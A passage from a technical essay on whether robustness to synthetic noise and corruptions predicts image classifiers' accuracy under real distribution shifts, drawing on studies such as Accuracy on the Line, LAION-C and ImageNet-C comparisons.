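Clean accuracy doesn't distinguish the models, but B scores well ahead of A in the noise test. In the field, the background is paired with the opposite answer, so B is always wrong and A is always right. The larger margin that protected B from noise now keeps its predictions on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

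Suppose the field has the same noise as the test, but the unstable feature changes sign in only a share r of cases. A's error rate is then 15.9 per cent, and B's is 2.3(1 − r) + 97.7r per cent. The two are equal at r = 0.14, so the noise ranking remains right as long as the feature changes sign in fewer than about one case in seven.

Changing the noise cannot remove this problem. A noise test uses the models, the old data and a chosen perturbation, all of which are the same whether or not the feature later reverses. A rule based only on the test results therefore selects the same model in both cases, and that choice is wrong in one of them. Clean accuracy has the same limitation. Determining which case applies requires knowledge of the field or data from it.

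Researchers have built data sets with this kind of reversal. In coloured versions of the handwritten digits, colour predicts the label in most of the data but the opposite label in one test group. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods stay accurate in the groups where colour helps and do poorly where it reverses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted misleading signals in medical data. When the signal was extremely strong, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped.

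Ford and colleagues found a milder reversal without a planted signal. Training a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on shot noise, which imitates the graininess of photos taken in dim light, from 59.3 to 91.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on images with reduced contrast from 92.2 to 58.9 per cent. Reducing contrast shifts an image in a particular direction, by moving all its pixels towards the same grey, and the extra distance from errors that the network gained under noise did not help in that direction.

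### Why accuracies often line up

Models often keep their order after a real shift, though reversals are possible. Taori and colleagues rely on this regularity when they measure effective robustness against a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives a theorem that explains how such a line can arise.

Their model has two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Inputs of class y scatter around the point yμ with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w is then right with probability Φ(w·μ/(σ|w|)). The shift replaces μ with αμ + βu, where u is a random direction of length 1, and replaces σ with γσ. Substituting these into the accuracy formula gives

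Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + (β/(γσ))·(w·u/|w|).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on the classifier, but in D dimensions a random direction has almost no component along w. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second term is no larger than

(β/(γσ))·√(2 ln(2/δ)/D).

In one of their simulations, D = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. If σ is 1, the second term changes accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in at least 95 per cent of shifts. Models with clean accuracies of 84.1 and 97.7 per cent would fall to about 75.8 and 91.9 per cent, so their ranking would stay the same.

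Adding equal Gaussian noise to every input value is a special case, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ above 1. It lowers the accuracy of every classifier that beats chance but does not change their ranking. In this idealised setting, the ranking under noise predicts the ranking after a real shift almost perfectly, but only because it is identical to the clean ranking.

Real data do not scatter equally in every direction. Neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, for instance, while fine differences between them are small. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction and together. Equal noise changes a classifier's accuracy from Φ(w·μ/√(wᵀΣw)) to

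Φ(w·μ/√(wᵀΣw + s²|w|²)).

Miller and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two arguments of Φ is then the same for all classifiers only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the scatter is equal in every direction. Otherwise, the classifiers don't all fall on one line. Two invented classifiers, each using one feature, show this.

| Accuracy, per cent | Clean | Equal noise, s = 1 | Noise with the data's own covariance |
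|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with class means ±1 and standard deviation 1 | 84.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Feature with class means ±0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 | 99.9 | 61.7 | 98.3 |

The second feature has a weak signal but very little noise. Adding equal noise to every feature overwhelms that signal and reverses the models' ranking. If the added noise has the same covariance as the data, the signal remains usable and the ranking doesn't change.

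Miller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models under both kinds of noise. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy under equal noise (R² = 0.44) but a good predictor of accuracy under covariance-matched noise (R² = 0.93). *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found a similar contrast in how often pairs of models give the same answer.

Noise that matches the data ranks models largely as clean accuracy does. Equal noise ranks them differently, but that ranking is better only if the real shift also disturbs faint features. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on newly collected CIFAR-10 test sets with an R² above 0.99, which left almost nothing for noise to explain. It left much more unexplained on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 to 95 per cent on the new one.

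Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, reach a similar result without assuming Gaussian data or linear classifiers. They assume instead that a more accurate model is right on nearly every input that a less accurate one gets right, and that the shift does not greatly change how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs among any three models. The first assumption is realistic for ImageNet. In every pair drawn from 66 models, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9 per cent of images. For about three-quarters of pairs, the figure was below 5 per cent.

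Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra construct three models with clean accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent that make their mistakes independently. A shift no larger than the one between two real ImageNet test sets can change their accuracies to 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 per cent, so the middle model ranks last. In the reversal example, A and B meet the first condition because neither makes mistakes on clean data, but the change of sign violates the second.

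### When accuracies line up the wrong way

Miller and colleagues' theorem needs the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show what can happen when it isn't. They consider nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer but on which a trained classifier has nonetheless put some weight. Suppose K of them have weights of equal size q, and the shift pushes each one against its weight by a on average, with independent variation of standard deviation σ. If aqK is at least m, a positively classified input with margin m flips with probability at least

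1 − exp[−(aqK − m)²/(2σ²q²K)].

With K = 100, q = 1, a = 0.5, σ = 1 and m = 10, the probability of a flip is 99.97 per cent. If these weights are the only ones, noise with the same standard deviation but no average push would flip the input 15.9 per cent of the time. The total effect of small pushes in a consistent direction grows in proportion to K, whereas that of independent noise grows in proportion to √K.

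Such weights can come from memorising wrong labels. A classifier can't fit a mislabelled example using the useful features, so it has to use irrelevant ones. In simulations with wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that more training data raised accuracy on familiar inputs and lowered it on shifted ones. They also trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the models fitted every training example, the models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. With correct labels, the relation was positive, as usual. It was also positive, but weaker, when models did not fit all the corrupted labels.

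The experiment shows that the reversal is possible, not that it is common, because labels this bad are rare. Sanyal and colleagues did not add a noise test, but one might have helped. Under the flip formula, weights on nuisance features increase |w|, which makes a classifier more sensitive to noise even when its clean accuracy is high.

### When to expect agreement

There are two reasons to expect a noise ranking to hold in real use. The first is that the real change resembles the noise. Suppose the real change is Gaussian with average d and covariance matrix C. A linear classifier then flips an input with a positive score with probability

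Φ(−(m + w·d)/√(wᵀCw)).

This equals the noise-test formula when d is zero and C is s² times the identity matrix. The match only needs to hold in the directions that the candidate models use. Random grain from a camera sensor may come close to matching, but a lamp that darkens every picture does not, because its average effect is far from zero.

The second reason is that one trait of the models drives performance under both noise and real shift, even if the noise looks nothing like real-world data. That trait may be clean accuracy, the confounder described earlier. It could also be something clean accuracy doesn't measure, such as a heavy reliance on faint features that both the noise and the real shift disturb. In that case, the noise test adds information beyond clean accuracy.

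A tester can partly separate these cases by comparing models with nearly equal clean accuracy. If the noise ranking still matches the real-world ranking among those models, clean accuracy doesn't explain the match. When the rankings agree because of a shared trait, the agreement also depends on which models are compared. A new model trained on different data may do well under noise for a different reason, in which case the earlier agreement doesn't show how well it will perform in real use.

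## Does the ranking survive a change in the type or strength of noise?

A tester who does not yet know what the real shift will look like can still repeat the test with another kind of noise, or with more of the same kind, and check whether the models keep their order. If the order changes, at most one of the different noise rankings can match the real ranking exactly.

### What Gaussian noise rewards

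*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* ranks 1,174 pretrained image classifiers by ImageNet accuracy, first on clean images and then under heavy Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 20 to 44 per cent of the full pixel range. Some models moved hundreds of places between the two rankings. The four below are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as one unit. The first three share a training recipe.

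| Patch side and image side, in pixels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Clean rank | Rank under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 224 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 1,075 | 569 |
| 16 and 224 | 79.2 | 62.2 | 862 | 487 |
| 16 and 384 | 81.1 | 60.2 | 676 | 524 |
| 16 and 384, other recipe | 84.2 | 54.9 | 302 | 657 |

Changes in rank exaggerate the changes in accuracy, because near 81 per cent clean accuracy a single percentage point covers about 110 places. But the last model starts 9.3 points ahead of the first and ends 3.5 points behind it, which would matter to a buyer.

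Much of this movement comes from the models' design. The first layer of a vision transformer combines all the pixels in a patch. Averaging k × k pixels with independent noise divides the noise variance by k², so 32-pixel patches leave a quarter as much variance as 16-pixel patches. Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels a side, with smoothing, leaves about a third of the noise variance. Both effects depend on the noise being independent across pixels. Fog changes neighbouring pixels together, and averaging does not remove it, so a model can rank higher under Gaussian noise for a reason that doesn't help it with fog. The 1,174 models were tested only on Gaussian noise, so their results can't show how much another corruption would reorder them.

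### Six groups of corruptions

Laugros and colleagues measured how much different corruptions have in common. They took 40, from blur to rotation, and asked of each pair whether training a network on one helps it with the other. Let R_b(m) be model m's accuracy under corruption b divided by its clean accuracy. Let m₀ be a network trained on clean images only, and m_a and m_b the same network trained with corruption a or b added. The share of the possible benefit on b that training on a delivers is

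[R_b(m_a) − R_b(m₀)] / [R_b(m_b) − R_b(m₀)].

Suppose that under blur, a network trained on clean images keeps 50 per cent of its accuracy, one trained on blur keeps 90 per cent, and one trained on noise keeps 60 per cent. Training on noise then gives a quarter of the improvement that training on blur gives (10 points out of 40). The overlap between the two corruptions is the average of this share and the equivalent share for blur training tested under noise, with negative results set to zero.

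Each corruption thus has a list of 40 overlap scores, and Laugros and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists. They got six groups: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions, and a mixed group with no recognisable theme.

They then checked the groups on 21 ImageNet classifiers that they had not used to form them. For every pair of corruptions, they correlated the classifiers' accuracy drops under one with their drops under the other. The average Pearson correlation was 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for corruptions in different groups. A straight line predicting one set of drops from the other accounts for 45 per cent of the variation at a correlation of 0.67 and 1 per cent at 0.10.

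Gaussian noise is a fine-grained corruption. Testing with it alone gives some indication of how accurate models will be under other fine-grained corruptions, but almost none of how much accuracy they will lose to blur, rotation or a change of lighting. Adding two more fine-grained corruptions, such as multiplicative noise and simulated sensor noise, does little to broaden the test.

The figure of 0.10 may understate the agreement an ordinary buyer would see. Fifteen of the 21 models had been specially treated to improve robustness, and several of these treatments target particular corruptions, which weakens the correlation between drops under different corruptions. Rankings by accuracy will usually agree better than rankings by drop, because higher clean accuracy raises a model's accuracy under every corruption. The grouping is still useful in practice because selections of corruptions that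 drew equally on all six groups tracked performance under natural shifts better than unbalanced ones.

### Turning up the strength

Changing only the amount of noise can also reorder models. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* gives a simple rule for when this happens. If model i has clean accuracy p_i and loses ρ_i points for each unit of noise, models i and j change places at strength

t* = (p_i − p_j) / (ρ_i − ρ_j).

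Its results include two versions of one transformer that differ only in image size. The 384-pixel version leads on clean images, by 85.99 to 84.53 per cent, and the 224-pixel version leads under noise, by 71.19 to 70.89. The 384-pixel version therefore starts 1.46 points ahead but loses 1.76 points more at the tested noise level (15.10 against 13.34). If both scores fall in a straight line as noise increases, they cross at 1.46/1.76, or 0.83, of that level, and a tester who had used half as much noise would have picked the 384-pixel version. Real curves bend, so the true crossing could lie elsewhere.

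In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossings under changes more realistic than pixel noise. They used an image generator with a small adapter, a set of changes to the generator's weights that they could scale by any strength s. As s increases, more snow appears in a picture of a fox, for example, while most of the scene stays the same. They made 14 shifts, six of weather and eight of style, at five strengths for 100 ImageNet classes, and tested more than 40 classifiers.

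Dünkel and colleagues found that the classifiers they compared kept the same order by accuracy drop at every strength of cartoon style. The order changed with the strength of painting style, where a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the others at low strengths and more at high ones. The researchers treat two models as tied when their error bars overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the changes. The order also changed under ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the effect is not limited to generated images.

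Averages over all 14 shifts show what a single summary score can conceal.

| Accuracy at strength | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average over all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The last model is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. It starts in third place, passes ResNet-50 at strength 1.5, draws level with ConvNeXt-B at 2 and leads at 2.5. ConvNeXt-B still ranks first on average. CLIP's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP in three of the four checks that removed generated pictures no longer showing the right object. Those checks could have kept the pictures that are easy for CLIP to classify.

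They also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Under snow, failures build up gradually as strength increases. Under cartoon style, most occur at a strength of about 1.5, perhaps because classifiers start to label the pictures "comic book", an ImageNet class. A cartoon test that stopped at strength 1 would miss nearly all of these failures.

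Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits at ten levels, raising the standard deviation by 0.08 each time on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They trained small networks on clean digits and the lightest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to help with shifted data. The networks that did best at level four lost over ten points of accuracy on average at level five. The ranking also changed, and networks that led under mild noise were often well behind others under strong noise.

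The ten-point loss does not by itself change a ranking. Li and colleagues list nine training methods with the average accuracy of each method's three best networks at level four. Between levels four and five, the leading method, CAD, fell from 94.1 to 78.7 per cent, while the runner-up, Mixup, fell from 93.2 to 84.1 and took the lead, so choosing the best method at level four would have meant choosing the wrong one for level five. Yet the two levels put 34 of the 36 pairs of methods in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.89), and levels four and six agree on 32 pairs (τ = 0.78). The order of the methods was much more stable than their accuracies. Individual networks probably changed places more often than these averages did.

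A ranking measured only at the highest strength may not hold at lower strengths. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on upright and steeply rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained only on upright ones.

### Familiar corruptions

A model may score well on blurred images only because its training data contained a lot of blur. This still helps a buyer with a shaky camera, but the score then gives no reason to expect the model to handle changes absent from its training data.

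An experiment in *LAION-C* shows how much a model's score can rise after training on a benchmark's distortions. One of the distortions redraws a photograph as short, bent vertical lines. At the strongest setting, a very large vision transformer classified 19.4 per cent of the images correctly, while guessing among the 16 classes would give about 6 per cent. After further training on images with the benchmark's own distortions, the same transformer got 90.0 per cent right, and its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Someone who saw only the second score might think the model was remarkably robust.

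Researchers usually try to prevent this by keeping the exact test corruptions out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that this precaution is not enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with various augmentations (random alterations of the training images) and tested them on motion blur, which was not one of the augmentations. Networks trained on shifted, sheared or rotated copies still did far better than a network trained on clean images, while networks trained on colour changes gained nothing. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid copies that are slightly out of line look much like a blur.

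A network may need very little exposure to a type of noise in training to handle it well. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image. Error under impulse noise stayed low unless the share of impulse noise in the mixture was close to zero.

One study tested how much published robustness methods depend on test corruptions resembling those in ImageNet-C. It used the ten least similar of 30 newly created corruptions, measuring similarity by a network's internal features. The ten include checkerboards, sparkles and rippling patterns. It set their severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C.

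| Training | Error on ImageNet-C, per cent | Error on the new corruptions, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every augmentation method does worse on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, though by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square areas of the training images, cuts the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. Five other models that don't rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new corruptions, so these are not simply harder.

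The ranking holds up better than the size of the gains. The order differs between the two columns for 4 of the 28 pairs of methods (τ = 0.71), including Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment, but the best two methods stay in place. Methods that mix many kinds of alteration generally kept more of their advantage. Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because a wide range of alterations is more likely to include something resembling a new corruption.

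### Models trained on the web

Developers who train on web-scale data can't easily exclude a corruption from it. *LAION-C* searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and readily found pictures resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. It replaced those corruptions with six distortions chosen to be rare on the web, and applied them at five severities to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

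The table gives the accuracy of the best person and of the best listed model on each distortion, averaged over severities.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent line segments replace it | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | Strips slide sideways and colours separate | 78.7 | 78.2 |
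| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become much lighter or darker | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover it | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Small pieces of other photographs cover it | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Among 40 models that scored at least 60 per cent on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet-C and LAION-C rankings had a τ of 0.66, so, ignoring ties, they put about one pair of models in six in opposite orders. LAION-C also spreads models' scores further apart. For nine models pretrained on a larger LAION collection, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other widely used tests of shifted images. Wider gaps make it easier to tell models apart with the same number of images.

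The τ of 0.66 does not show that exposure inflated the ImageNet-C scores. Stickers and checkerboards are different kinds of corruption from blur and noise, and such a change can reorder models even when none of them was trained on either. The LAION-C ranking is also close to the ranking by clean accuracy. *LAION-C* lists both scores for 16 classifiers, and the two rankings agree on 110 of the 118 pairs that are not tied on clean accuracy. Those classifiers range from old and weak to recent and strong, which makes agreement more likely, but the rankings still agree on 38 of 44 such pairs among the ten classifiers above 85 per cent clean accuracy.

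Models can also rank differently under two distortions that both hide the object. BEiT-v2-L scores 43.8 per cent on stickers, ahead of the larger transformer ViT-H at 24.6, but only 11.8 per cent on geometric shapes, where ViT-H scores 64.4. A test therefore needs several distortions, even when they are chosen for their novelty.

For the human comparison, 19 university students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then picked one of the 16 classes, giving 11,400 answers. They averaged 47.0 per cent, and the best model, a large transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5 per cent. In studies from a few years earlier, people had done far better than models on distorted images.

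This is progress, but it may not all come from better recognition of objects. At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object, and some models seem to identify it from the visible background. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures. Their error consistency, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical mistakes, was between 0.15 and 0.45. A model that relies on backgrounds could do well on pictures with stickers but fail when familiar objects appear in new places.

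### When the training data are unknown

Not having seen a type of noise in training can hurt a model as much as having seen it would help, but the cause is rarely clear from a test score. Li and colleagues compared digit classifiers built on top of CLIP with networks trained from scratch. Both did equally well on clean digits, but at the lightest noise level, one CLIP-based classifier fell more than 40 points behind the networks trained from scratch. Li and colleagues suspect that Gaussian noise was very rare in CLIP's training images.

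*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* offers a different explanation for CLIP's trouble with noise. CLIP divides pixel values by about 0.26 before an image enters the network, while many other vision transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as large in CLIP's input. When the researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model on photographs of pets, changing this scaling raised its accuracy under noise from 76.3 to 87.2 per cent. Scaling can't be the whole cause, though, because a transformer trained on labelled images and fine-tuned with CLIP's scaling still got 88.2 per cent right under noise.

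A buyer could not tell from the noise scores alone whether CLIP's weakness came from its training data or from a scaling constant that a developer can change. A weakness caused by scaling could extend to other changes in pixel values, while one caused by missing data might be limited to Gaussian noise.

### Building a broader test

These results favour a test that averages scores within each of several groups of corruptions, then across the groups with equal weight. Otherwise, three kinds of grain would count three times as much as one change of lighting. The six groups that Laugros and colleagues found are a reasonable starting point for photographs. Each group needs at least a mild, a medium and a strong setting. With one corruption per group, six groups at three severities take 18 runs over the test images for each model.

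The tester should then publish the ranking for each group and severity alongside the overall average. If model A beats model B in every group at every severity, the choice between them does not depend on which noise the tester picked. If B wins only under strong blur, the buyer needs to know how much blur to expect. If two models keep changing places, it is best to report the pair as undecided, even when their averages differ.

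Some corruptions should stay out of training. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data, with one set for developing a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. Removing only the exact test corruption from training is not enough, because training on overlaid copies of a picture can have a similar effect to training on blur. If a model's training data are secret, the tester has to invent distortions that are unlikely to be in the data and keep some of them private. *LAION-C* asks developers not to train on its images except for analysis, but the images are public, so a future web crawl could collect them.

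## Does synthetic robustness predict natural robustness in image classification?

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, because hundreds of trained classifiers use its 1,000 classes and researchers have collected several natural test sets for those classes.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes |
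| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust | Frames from videos |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings |

Two studies of these test sets seem to contradict each other. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions barely predicts robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24. Laugros and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.857 for the same test set.

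### After accounting for clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues first compared clean accuracy with accuracy under distribution shift for 78 standard models. A straight line on the logit scale fitted the results with an r² that rounds to 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. For standard models, clean accuracy therefore predicts nearly the whole ranking on ImageNetV2.

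They then tested whether synthetic robustness explains differences in accuracy under natural shifts that clean accuracy doesn't. They used only the non-standard models, which had been either modified to improve robustness or trained on extra data. For each model, they calculated effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) under synthetic and natural shifts, and correlated the two.

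| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.05 | −0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Colour saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

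A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Robustness to Gaussian noise, the most common choice for a noise test, is an even weaker predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, though it correlates moderately with robustness on the video frames. Robustness to changes in brightness and saturation is the best predictor for the two sets of photographs.

Brightness and saturation probably predict natural robustness less well than their figures suggest, because they are the best of 43 individual tests. The figures also depend on how the corrupted images are produced. The values in the table come from ImageNet-C's published image files, which use JPEG compression. When Taori and colleagues applied the same brightness change in memory, without saving the images, the correlation with ImageNetV2 fell from 0.56 to 0.34.

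Training on a corruption that predicts natural robustness does not make a model robust to natural shift either. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point under that corruption, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19. A buyer can use robustness to the corruption as a proxy when choosing between models, even if the link isn't causal, but the proxy stops working once developers train for it.

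Taori and colleagues limit their claim to averages over many corruptions and leave open the possibility that particular corruptions predict particular natural shifts. They also note that their natural test sets cover only a few of the shifts that occur in practice, and that corruptions are worth studying for their own sake.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the study, wanted evidence beyond ImageNet and questioned whether a straight line on the logit scale is the best way to control for clean accuracy. One argued that ImageNetV2 was a poor main example because much of the accuracy lost on it could come from subtle effects of how its makers selected images. The reviewer softened this point after learning that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but still preferred ObjectNet. Using ObjectNet as the main example would have strengthened the study's conclusion,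 since the correlation for ObjectNet is −0.01.

### How much is left to predict

A low correlation can also arise because the models differ little in natural robustness. In Taori and colleagues' list of models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges only from −1.35 to 2.09 points. Four ordinary ResNet-50s with the same design and training images range from −0.77 to 0.31. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 65 per cent also has a standard error of about half a point from sampling, although models tested on the same images share part of that error. Some of the variation is therefore due to chance, which no noise test could predict.

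Accuracy gains can be far larger on synthetic corruptions than on natural shifts. A ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, classifies 58.3 per cent of corrupted images correctly, compared with 41.6 per cent for a ResNet-50 with standard training. On ImageNetV2, the two models' accuracies are within about half a percentage point of each other.

The list also includes groups of models with nearly equal clean accuracy, and comparing models within these groups is closer to a buyer's problem. Among seven models with clean accuracies between 79.74 and 79.90 per cent, 19 of the 21 pairs are in the same order by accuracy under corruption as by effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among ten models between 75.5 and 76.2 per cent, the order matches for only 29 of 44 pairs, excluding one tie. The corruption test therefore gives some indication of performance on ImageNetV2,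 at least in these two groups, but it is unreliable, and using it rarely gains more than a point or two.

Ranking models by their performance on corrupted images can also give a clearly wrong order for ImageNetV2. The second group includes the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes of images. The ResNet-50 is 11 points ahead on corrupted images but more than 2 points behind on ImageNetV2.

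Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a more systematic failure in their CIFAR-10 networks with weights removed. When they used one family of removal methods, networks with higher clean accuracy tended to do better on newly collected photographs but worse under Gaussian noise (an average R² of 0.47). A Gaussian noise test would therefore tend to give lower ranks to the networks that do better on new photographs.

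### Balanced selections of corruptions

Laugros and colleagues asked which corruptions a test should include in order to track natural shifts. They drew on the six groups into which they had sorted their 40 corruptions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose n of the six groups at random, then k corruptions from each.
2. Average each model's accuracy drop over the chosen corruptions.
3. Calculate Pearson's correlation between these averages and the models' accuracy drops on a natural test set.
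4. Repeat for 1,000 random selections and average the correlations.

They did this for 21 models and five natural test sets, and compared the results with ImageNet-C.

| Corruptions in the test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (15) | 0.857 | 0.807 | 0.642 | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.702 |
| Three from each of two groups (6) | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.635 | 0.651 | 0.668 |
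| One from each of six groups (6) | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.716 |
| Two from each of six groups (12) | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.721 | 0.697 | 0.717 | 0.740 |
| Three from each of six groups (18) | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.748 |

The variety of corruptions in a test matters more than their number. Six corruptions from six different groups predict natural robustness slightly better on average than ImageNet-C's fifteen. Balance between the groups also helps. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions so that some groups had many more than others, the average for a twelve-corruption test fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

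However, the improvement over ImageNet-C is small, and ImageNet-C remains the better predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The balanced selections do better on ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Even this interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were independent, and many are versions of the same few networks.

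### Why the two studies differ

The main difference is that Laugros and colleagues correlate raw accuracy drops. They acknowledge that comparing drops only makes sense for models with similar clean accuracy, and state that their models meet this condition. The full set of 21 models does not meet it. Taori and colleagues list clean accuracies for models of the same types: 62.4 per cent for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, 69.8 for a ResNet-18, 76.1 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 84.2 for a large ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram images, a range of almost 22 points. The condition holds better between a treated model and its untreated counterpart, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 still fails it, at almost 14 points below the ordinary ResNet-50.

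Differences in clean accuracy can produce a correlation between models' accuracy drops under natural shifts and under synthetic corruptions, even when no model is unusually robust. For example, if a natural shift lowers the logit of every model's accuracy by 0.7 and a corruption lowers it by 1.5, both drops depend only on the model's clean accuracy.

| Clean accuracy | Accuracy under natural shift | Drop | Accuracy under corruption | Drop |
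|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 53.7 | 16.3 | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| 80 | 66.5 | 13.5 | 47.2 | 32.8 |
| 90 | 81.7 | 8.3 | 66.8 | 23.2 |

All three invented models lie exactly on both trend lines, so their effective robustness is zero on both. Their two sets of accuracy drops still have a correlation of 0.99, because both drops shrink as clean accuracy rises. A buyer who already knew the models' clean accuracy would learn nothing more from the corruption test.

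Something similar probably inflates the real figures. Thirteen of the 21 models have a close match in Taori and colleagues' list, and among these thirteen, clean accuracy correlates at −0.61 with the drop under corruption. If a model's drop on a natural test set depended linearly on clean accuracy and on nothing else, the synthetic and natural drops would still correlate at 0.61. That is higher than the 0.565 correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and not far below most of the other values. It is well below the 0.857 for ImageNetV2, and the difference could reflect a real link or the eight models without a match.

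The choice of models also affects the correlation. Laugros and colleagues include six ordinary models, which Taori and colleagues leave out of their correlations. Laugros and colleagues also have so few models that one or two can dominate the result. For instance, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that pretraining on Instagram cut a ResNeXt's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent. A model this far from the others, with small drops under both kinds of shift, can raise Pearson's coefficient a lot. ImageNet-R may not even be a shift for this model, because Instagram is full of drawings and paintings.

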